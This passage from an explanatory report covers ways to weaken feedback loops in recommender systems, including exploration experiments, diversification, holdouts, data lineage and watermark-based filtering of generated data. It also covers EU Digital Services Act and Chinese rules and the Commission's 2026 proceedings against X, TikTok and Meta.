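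Krauth and colleagues also compared their correction with a model trained on randomly chosen items, which avoids the feedback loop. The model trained on random data usually made more accurate predictions. In a simulation with films from MovieLens, the correction made users' recommendations less alike. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, however, both the correction and the random data made recommendations more alike than uncorrected retraining did. Feedback had apparently reduced homogenisation there, so breaking a feedback loop doesn't guarantee more variety.

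Stoecker and colleagues list two other forms of weighting that have been tested with real users, one on a video service and one for news. Weighting by exposure addresses the ML model loop, but it doesn't stop recommendations from changing people's tastes (the individual loop). It also doesn't correct for clicks that an item gets because of its prominent position (an outcome loop), unless the propensities account for position too.

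### Exploration

Exploration collects the missing evidence instead of estimating it. Its main drawback is that people see more items they may not like, and ordinary live tests often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that those tests miss most of the benefit because, if one group's feed helps a new video become popular, the comparison group can watch it too.

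The researchers, most of them at Google, therefore divided both the users and the videos on a short-video platform. In each arm of the experiment, for example, 5% of users could see only their own 5% of the videos. The equal shares matter because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would barely change which videos succeed.

One arm reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it had to compete normally. More than twice as many videos then received over 100 positive interactions within a week as in the arm that didn't explore. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed 10,000 interactions, and the increase was similar at 1 million and 10 million. So exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The difference between the arms widened over time, partly because creators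 in the exploration arm produced more successful videos.

The evidence on users' satisfaction is less direct. In another experiment, Su and colleagues randomly removed part of the catalogue for each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. Larger cuts caused larger declines, and the declines grew over time. The researchers infer that a larger pool of successful videos would increase satisfaction, but acknowledge that the benefit could level off. They measured satisfaction by predicting how users would answer a survey, so an error in that prediction could affect the result.

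A third experiment isolated the ML model loop. Su and colleagues kept separate logs for a system that explored and one that did not, and trained a ranking model on each set of logs. They then ran both models in the same system, without exploration. The models differed only in their training data. The one trained on exploration data led to higher satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. This is the strongest evidence here that exploration can weaken a real feedback loop.

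The system in the third experiment explored by Thompson sampling, which replaced each video's predicted score with a random draw around it, from a wider range when the prediction was uncertain. Suppose one video has a predicted completion rate of 40%, give or take 2 points, and a newer one has 35%, give or take 10. The newer video will rank above the other about 31% of the time. If it does badly, the range narrows and it appears less often.

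Su and colleagues also spent six weeks testing a method that estimates this uncertainty with less computation. The table compares this method with two newer systems that use language or vision-language models to suggest unfamiliar videos.

| Live test | Change in variety | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues (2023) | 1.25% more topics with positive interactions | More satisfied daily users |
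| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 0.04% more topics that users engaged with | Watch time up 0.04% |
| *NEXT* (2026) | 0.51% more distinct videos shown | Watch time up 0.53% |

The measures differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Small percentages can matter on platforms of this size, but none of these results suggests a large change in what a typical person watches.

### When another model blocks the exploration

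*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a Google language model describes a user's existing interests and proposes related new ones. Another model finds matching videos, and the platform's usual ranker decides which of them to show. In a live test lasting over 30 days, videos matching the new interests were shown 40.91% less often than those matching existing interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they were shown.

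This suggests that the ranker underrated unfamiliar videos, so the original feedback loop was still active one stage later. But the figure covers only the videos that the ranker let through, and the rejected ones may have been worse. Showing users a random sample of the rejected videos would show whether they were. Rankers can also overrate unfamiliar items, as Taobao's did when it predicted too many clicks in unfamiliar categories.

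The language model introduces its own faults. When Wang and colleagues surveyed users about its descriptions, some complained that the interests were outdated or inferred from occasional viewing. The live system also used a small student model that had learned from a larger teacher model. In earlier tests, the student model had struggled to propose creative new interests.

Exploration models can themselves be part of the feedback loop. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that many of them learn from past shifts in users' interests, which the old recommender influenced. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) found, in a live test of over 30 days, that a language model that reasoned about the videos themselves produced more novelty than existing exploration models.

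People also differ in how much novelty they will accept. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines "exploration saturation" as the point where more exploration no longer benefits a user and may reduce relevance or engagement. A platform that explores equally with everyone could therefore do the most harm to the people who tolerate it least. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, exploration usually slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't always stop it.

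### Diversification and calibration

Diversification makes the items in a list less alike. In a common method called maximal marginal relevance, the system fills the list one place at a time with the item that has the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a rock song is already in first place. A second rock song with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.325. A jazz song with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.43, so it takes second place although the listener is less likely to play it.

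*Exploration on Demand* (2025) presents a method that produced the most varied and unexpected lists of those tested. For users with long histories, it reduced the average similarity between items in a list from 0.34 to 0.26. But its lists were substantially less relevant than those from a standard recommender or from maximal marginal relevance.

Calibration instead aims to match the mix of a person's interests. If 70% of someone's listening is rock and 30% is jazz, a calibrated list of ten has seven rock songs and three jazz songs. An ordinary ranker may choose ten rock songs because each is individually a safer choice. Someone who listens only to rock would get a calibrated list with no jazz, whereas diversification might add some.

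There is little evidence on these remedies from live platforms. Diversification and calibration usually change the finished list of recommendations, but only three of the 24 studies in Stoecker and colleagues' review did this. Two were simulations of music services. The third was a field study on a video service. It calibrated recommendations to reduce popularity bias and measured performance but not fairness. Platforms can also reorder a list to demote one kind of content, as in the experiment that moved hostile posts down X's feed.

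Calibration can stop a recommender from narrowing someone's listening further, but it preserves any narrowing that has already happened. If years of recommendations have shifted a listener's mix of music from 50/50 to 70/30, the system will treat 70/30 as that person's taste. Listening data from before the recommender existed, or searches the listener started, would give a better target.

### Preference amplification on Facebook

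*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) combines a model of changing tastes with a test on Facebook users. The model gives each item a score, which is positive if the system predicts that the user will like it. The chance of showing an item is proportional to e^(β × score). An item with a score of 1 is therefore 1.6 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0 when β = 0.5, and 7.4 times as likely when β = 2.

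The model assumes that people like high-scoring items even more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items even less. For a moderately sensitive user and an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. The system learns from the extra likes and raises the score, but the true chance of a like remains higher than the new prediction. Unlike in Jiang and colleagues' model, items share features, so a like for one video also raises the scores of similar ones.

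Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items are varied enough, the system's estimates of a user's preferences stay constant only when they correspond to a user who is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the estimates keep growing stronger. This result follows largely from the assumption about users, so it doesn't show that real people behave this way.

In simulations with 100,000 items, the researchers first reduced the share of problematic items from 1% to as little as 0.1%. The system still showed more and more of them to a user who liked them, because similar but harmless items led it to them. Making the system learn more slowly from each response worked better, but it would also take longer to detect a genuine change of interest.

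Changing the learning rate was not feasible on the live platform, so the Facebook experiment used a simpler remedy. It covered people if more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week had borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of these users, the researchers multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. A comparison group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

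The first group saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the second, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The remedy therefore didn't appear to reduce engagement, at least among these heavily exposed users. A fixed penalty should have most of its effect at once, so the growing difference in exposure is what one would expect if the loop were weakening. But the researchers didn't measure whether people's interest in the videos had changed. Removing the penalty and checking whether exposure returned to its old level would have helped to show whether it had.

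The remedy also relied on a classifier to identify borderline videos. If the classifier misses some, people keep seeing them and the ranker keeps learning from their responses.

### Groups and data that a model has not touched

Other remedies, such as holdouts, make faults easier to find. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whose recommendations do not use a particular model. Suppose a music service starts using listener profiles written by a language model, but leaves 2% of listeners without them. If plays of folk music then fall only among listeners with profiles, the profiles are probably responsible.

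A holdout group isn't enough if one ranker learns from all users. Faulty profiles would change what most people play, the ranker would learn from those plays, and the holdout group would eventually get worse recommendations too. Engineers would then see no difference between the groups and might rule out the real cause. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping separate logs, so that each model learns only from its own group's data. Their live experiment is also the strongest test of this remedy, although they used it to measure the value of exploration, not to find a fault.

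Separate training costs more and gives the smaller group's model less data. People in the holdout also miss any real improvement. The separation is incomplete if the groups share a catalogue or talk to each other.

Krauth and colleagues suggest a more precise measure of the feedback loop itself:

effect of feedback = result when trained on the system's own choices − result when trained on random choices

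A simulation can calculate both terms easily, but a real platform has to show random recommendations to its users. If users click on around 10% of recommendations, a comparison of 10,000 random recommendations with 10,000 ordinary ones has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, assuming the showings are independent. With a million of each, the margin would be about 0.08 points.

### Frozen signals and records of origin

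A team can protect its model from sudden upstream changes by using a frozen copy of the upstream model, which Sculley and colleagues recommend for unstable inputs. In the earlier advertising example, a frozen copy would have kept supplying the old predictions while engineers trained and tested a new downstream model on the corrected ones. They could then have switched both models at once.

This would also have caught the improved depth model that made car detection worse. However, it requires running two versions, and the frozen one may become outdated. For instance, a frozen summary of members' profiles would miss new jobs. Freezing also doesn't prevent feedback through users, whose behaviour continues to change the training data.

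Records of data origin, often called data lineage, help after something has gone wrong. For a recommender, each training example would ideally include:

- the version of the ranker that chose the item, and the item's propensity;
- the versions of any upstream models that supplied labels or features;
- whether a person or a model produced the response and the content.

If a training log records which model outputs each example used, engineers can remove the examples affected by a faulty model and retrain. Without those records, if a profile model was faulty from 3 to 9 March, they would have to discard the whole week's data or leave the faulty data in place. They have an equal need for records of which systems use each model's output, because a system that uses it without declaring so won't appear in the training log.

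Support for frozen copies and lineage comes mainly from engineering experience and cases such as the stock-trading system whose operators couldn't tell which version had made which recommendation. A company could run a simple controlled test by introducing a known fault into a copy of its system and timing how long engineers with and without these tools take to find it. Neither tool can trace influence that passes between companies through people's behaviour.

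### Human data and filters

For models trained on generated content, the best-supported remedy is to keep human data in the training data. In the laboratory experiments on model collapse, accumulating data and adding new human data both limited errors. Xie and Hu warn that the settings for generating text also matter, because settings that favour the most probable words remove rare expressions, which are then missing from the next model's training data. They recommend watching for less varied phrasing and worse results on rare subjects, both of which tend to appear early, so that developers can return to an earlier version.

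The cost is that human data are expensive, and a recommender needs exploration as well as a fresh supply of clicks.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, tried to make each generation's data safer by filtering them. They describe repeated training as a random walk, in which sampling errors push the model's parameters a little further in some direction each time. Earlier theory had shown that developers could contain the walk by generating ever larger samples. The filter instead selects generated samples that pull the parameters back, so that

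new squared error ≤ (1 − c) × old squared error

where c is between 0 and 1 and gets larger as the error grows. With a constant c of 0.1, and no new errors, ten rounds would reduce the squared error to 35% of its initial value.

To train the filter, someone has to label samples as good or bad, and the "error" is the distance from an estimate based on the good samples. If the good samples are not typical of the full population, the filter pulls the model towards the wrong point, as in the earlier hospital example. Han and colleagues tested their filter on data simulated from a bell curve, and such data are far simpler than posts or product descriptions.

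### Watermarks and the accuracy of detection

Xie and Hu also describe proposals to watermark generated data so that it can be identified and removed before training. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the generating model slightly favours one half. Readers do not notice the difference, but a detector with the key can identify the text by counting the favoured words.

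Ordinary text should contain about 50% favoured words. The probability that it reaches 60% by chance is about 0.3% for a 200-word article and about 10% for a 50-word product description. Short posts and descriptions, which make up much of what recommenders rank, are therefore much harder to classify than articles.

An imperfect detector of machine-written text can still help. If 90 of every 100 new texts are machine-written, a detector that removes 90% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the human ones leaves 9 machine texts and 9.5 human ones. The generated share falls from 90% to 49%. In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, a share below half was low enough for errors to shrink as quickly as with purely human data. If the detector caught only 70% of the machine texts, the generated share would still be 74%.

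This arithmetic assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If the detector tends to remove plain or formulaic human writing, the remaining data will underrepresent people who write that way. Watermarks identify only text from models whose developers add them, and heavy rewriting can erase the signal. An accuracy figure from one set of models may therefore not apply to another, or to the same platform a year later. To find the current figure for its own content, a platform would have to test the detector regularly on posts of known origin, including human posts edited by a language model.

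## Legal duties and official investigations of recommender systems

Platforms can ignore the remedies above unless a law requires them. The European Union's main law on recommender systems is the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect the same year.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Six duties in the text published by the Council of the EU matter most for recommenders. The first applies to all but the smallest platforms, and the other five only to very large services.

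- Disclosure (Article 27): a platform must state its main ranking parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance.
- A feed without profiling (Article 38): each recommender must have at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests.
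- Risk assessment (Article 34): at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess "systemic risks". These cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic discourse, public security, public health, gender-based violence, minors, and physical and mental well-being.
- Mitigation (Article 35): the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which may include testing and changing its recommender.
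- Audit (Article 37): an independent organisation checks compliance every year at the company's expense and gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion. Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or why it won't.
- Data access (Article 40): regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU.

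### Which duties reach a feedback loop

None of these articles mentions retraining or feedback loops. Disclosure concerns individual recommendations. For example, a user who reads that a feed favours posts likely to attract comments learns why a post appeared, but not that their own comment will help train later versions of the model.

The option without profiling interrupts one part of the loop, since a person's past clicks no longer determine what that person sees. Popular items can still become more popular. A list of the day's most-played songs uses no personal profiles, yet it works like the leader-only rule in the two-song example. A chronological feed also still includes posts from accounts that people followed because of earlier recommendations, as the experiment on X found.

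Risk assessment and mitigation can cover a whole feedback loop. Companies must consider how their data practices and the design of their recommenders affect each risk, and must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The law's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding by themselves, add that these documents should include data from tests of algorithms, so that each assessment can build on the last. An investigator could use the documents to check whether a problem had grown from year to year.

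However, these articles apply to a loop only if it contributes to a listed risk. Media pluralism is part of the fundamental rights on the list, so a loop that drives small news outlets out of people's feeds could count. The articles probably don't cover a loop that only makes everyone's music more alike.

Data access could supply the missing evidence, and the recitals mention training data as data regulators may request. But a company can ask for a researcher's request to be changed if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Propensities would be among the most useful data for studying a loop, but a platform that never logged them could truthfully say it doesn't have them. Article 40 also doesn't give researchers the right to have a platform run a randomised experiment.

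### Where enforcement stands

The European Commission enforces these duties on very large services. It first opens formal proceedings and may then issue preliminary findings, which set out its suspicions and let the company reply. Only a final decision can establish a breach, and it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The table shows the state of proceedings in early December 2026.

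| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Transparency rules | Decision in late 2025, with a €120 million fine |
| X | Recommender, including the switch to Grok-based ranking | Investigation open |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their recommenders | Preliminary finding, 10 July 2026 |
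| Meta | "Rabbit holes" on Instagram and Facebook | Investigation open |

The Commission has therefore not yet found that any of these three companies' ranking breaks the law. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X was fined for breaching transparency rules and that the US government is joining the court challenge to the fine. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting the infringements.

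The European Commission opened its investigation of X's recommender in December 2023. In January 2026, it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it was extending the investigation. The extension covers X's switch to a "Grok-based recommender system", according to the longer version of the announcement carried by IT-Online. The model in that system learns from users' behaviour, as other rankers do.

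On the same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation of Grok's other functions on X, including its use to make sexualised images of real people. On 3 December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the Commission's work on Grok as unfinished.

The Grok investigation is partly about whether X assessed the risks of the new functions before launching them. The same duty would apply to a new ranker if it was likely to have a critical impact. Timing matters for feedback loops because a new ranker starts changing the data as soon as it goes live. An assessment six months later would have no unaffected baseline unless X had kept some users on the old system, with separate training data.

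Meta's case deals mainly with features that keep people scrolling. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission calls for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It makes similar demands of TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). Both recommenders could keep people watching too long without being retrained, so these findings concern feedback loops only indirectly.

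### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November finding against TikTok comes closest to a case about a feedback loop. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a cycle in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more often the feed recommends similar ones. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

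Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release and an account by the news site The Record. Commission officials told The Record that investigators had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless one at a time.

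According to the Commission, TikTok's measures for varying the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and pressing "not interested" may not change the feed because viewing time takes priority. Suppose a feed adds one point to a topic's score each time a user watches a video to the end, and subtracts three each time the user presses "not interested". If someone finishes ten diet videos and then presses the button once, the score for diet videos is still seven.

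The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on stated preferences, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that people give without meaning to, but the feedback loop could continue through likes, which also depend on what the feed has shown. TikTok could measure the effect by ignoring viewing time for a random group of users and counting how many similar videos they get in a row.

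TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok accepts in its own risk report for 2025 that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video is within the rules. The dispute is therefore largely about how serious the problem is and whether TikTok's measures work.

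According to The Record, a proposed EU law introduced in September 2026, the KIDS Act, would bar platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone.

### Who uses a feed without profiling

Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the Digital Services Act, wanted platforms to switch off personalised recommendations by default. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) quotes a Euractiv report that this proposal failed and that lawmakers settled on an alternative that users must select. In *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, the duty to offer an option without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

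There is little public evidence on how many Europeans use these options, and the DSA does not require platforms to include the number in their transparency reports. The experiment on X gives a rough indication from the US, where about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, but they were paid volunteers, not a representative sample.

Many people never change a default, so the fact that most stay with a ranked feed doesn't prove that they prefer it. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the algorithm's selection only slightly. Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on a chronological feed, but a less engaging feed isn't necessarily worse. A platform could separate preference from habit by randomly assigning new users to one of the two feeds and counting how many switch in each direction.

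In October 2025, in urgent proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. If an app resets the choice each time it opens, low use of the alternative feed is weak evidence of what people want.

### China's rules and the campaign against "information cocoons"

China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services took effect in March 2022. They apply to recommendation services of any size, and their opt-out goes further than the DSA's. Providers must offer users either an option that is not based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the personal tags used to target them.

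Providers must also regularly check their models, data and results, and must not design models that induce addiction. The provisions encourage them to remove repetitive content and break up runs of similar items. Services able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The regulator and three other government bodies ran a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025. One of its targets was the "information cocoon", the usual Chinese term for something close to a filter bubble. Companies had to prevent cocoons, vary their recommendations and stop pushing very similar content to keep people hooked. They also had to provide controls such as a "not interested" button. The European Commission now considers this kind of control too weak on TikTok.

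It is hard to tell how well companies have complied. The public register of algorithms shows whether a company has filed a description, but not whether its feed has become more varied. Fan and colleagues found that Taobao's video feed showed few unfamiliar categories, but this isn't evidence of a breach because the rules set no minimum level of variety. Comparing the same feed before and after the campaign would be more informative, especially with a feed that the campaign did not cover as a control.

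### Are the risks too vague to audit?

An auditor can easily check whether a feed without profiling exists, but will find it much harder to check whether a company has "diligently" assessed a risk to civic discourse. AlgorithmWatch's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* calls the law "remarkably quiet" on how companies should conduct an assessment.

Isola found that TikTok's report gives one set of ratings to a broad category that includes extended use, repeated content and social comparison. The report rates the risk "Medium-High" before TikTok's measures and "Medium" after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules. But its measure against repetition deals with videos that follow the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether that measure works. The report also doesn't state how much repetition the system allows.

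The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly report that includes best practices for reducing risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) finds that the first report named no best practices and mostly summarised information that was already public.

Defenders of the approach expect it to improve through repetition. *Making systemic risk assessments work* argues that assessments and the involvement of outside groups can strengthen each other in a "virtuous loop". The broad wording also helps, because the Commission could act on rabbit holes even though the law doesn't mention them and a precise list written in 2022 might have left them out.

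This reply is convincing only if regulators specify how to measure compliance with the broad duties. To test for rabbit holes, an auditor could take users who have just watched their first video about extreme dieting, count how many of their next 100 recommendations are on the same theme, and repeat the count a week later. If the number rose from 5 to 30 for those users but stayed at 5 for a randomly chosen group for whom the system had ignored that first video, the feedback loop would be the likely cause. Until the Commission or the Board sets such a test, two competent auditors could reach opposite opinions about the same feed.

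### Ranking rules and free speech

Another objection is that a government with power over ranking can bury speech it dislikes without banning it. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* reports that the US government has criticised the EU's actions against large technology companies over censorship, and that the dispute has led to threats of tariffs.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also applies to lawful speech. Under its recitals, companies should pay attention to misleading content even when it is legal, and could make "authoritative information sources" more visible. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the European Commission can use Article 36 to require platforms to take measures for up to three months. Changing algorithms is one example given in the recitals.

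One safeguard is that companies must consider how any measure affects fundamental rights, particularly freedom of expression. Companies also choose the specific measures themselves, even in a crisis, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, as X has done. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta case as "contestable".

Companies also determine which speech spreads when they choose ranking weights, as X did when it favoured posts likely to attract replies, so leaving ranking to them isn't neutral.

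The danger depends on what a regulator asks for. An order to ignore viewing time applies equally to every subject, including criticism of the government, whereas an order to promote trusted sources requires someone to decide which sources deserve trust. China's provisions combine both kinds of rule. They encourage providers to break up repetitive content but also require them to uphold "mainstream values". A feed could satisfy both by covering dozens of subjects from a single political viewpoint.
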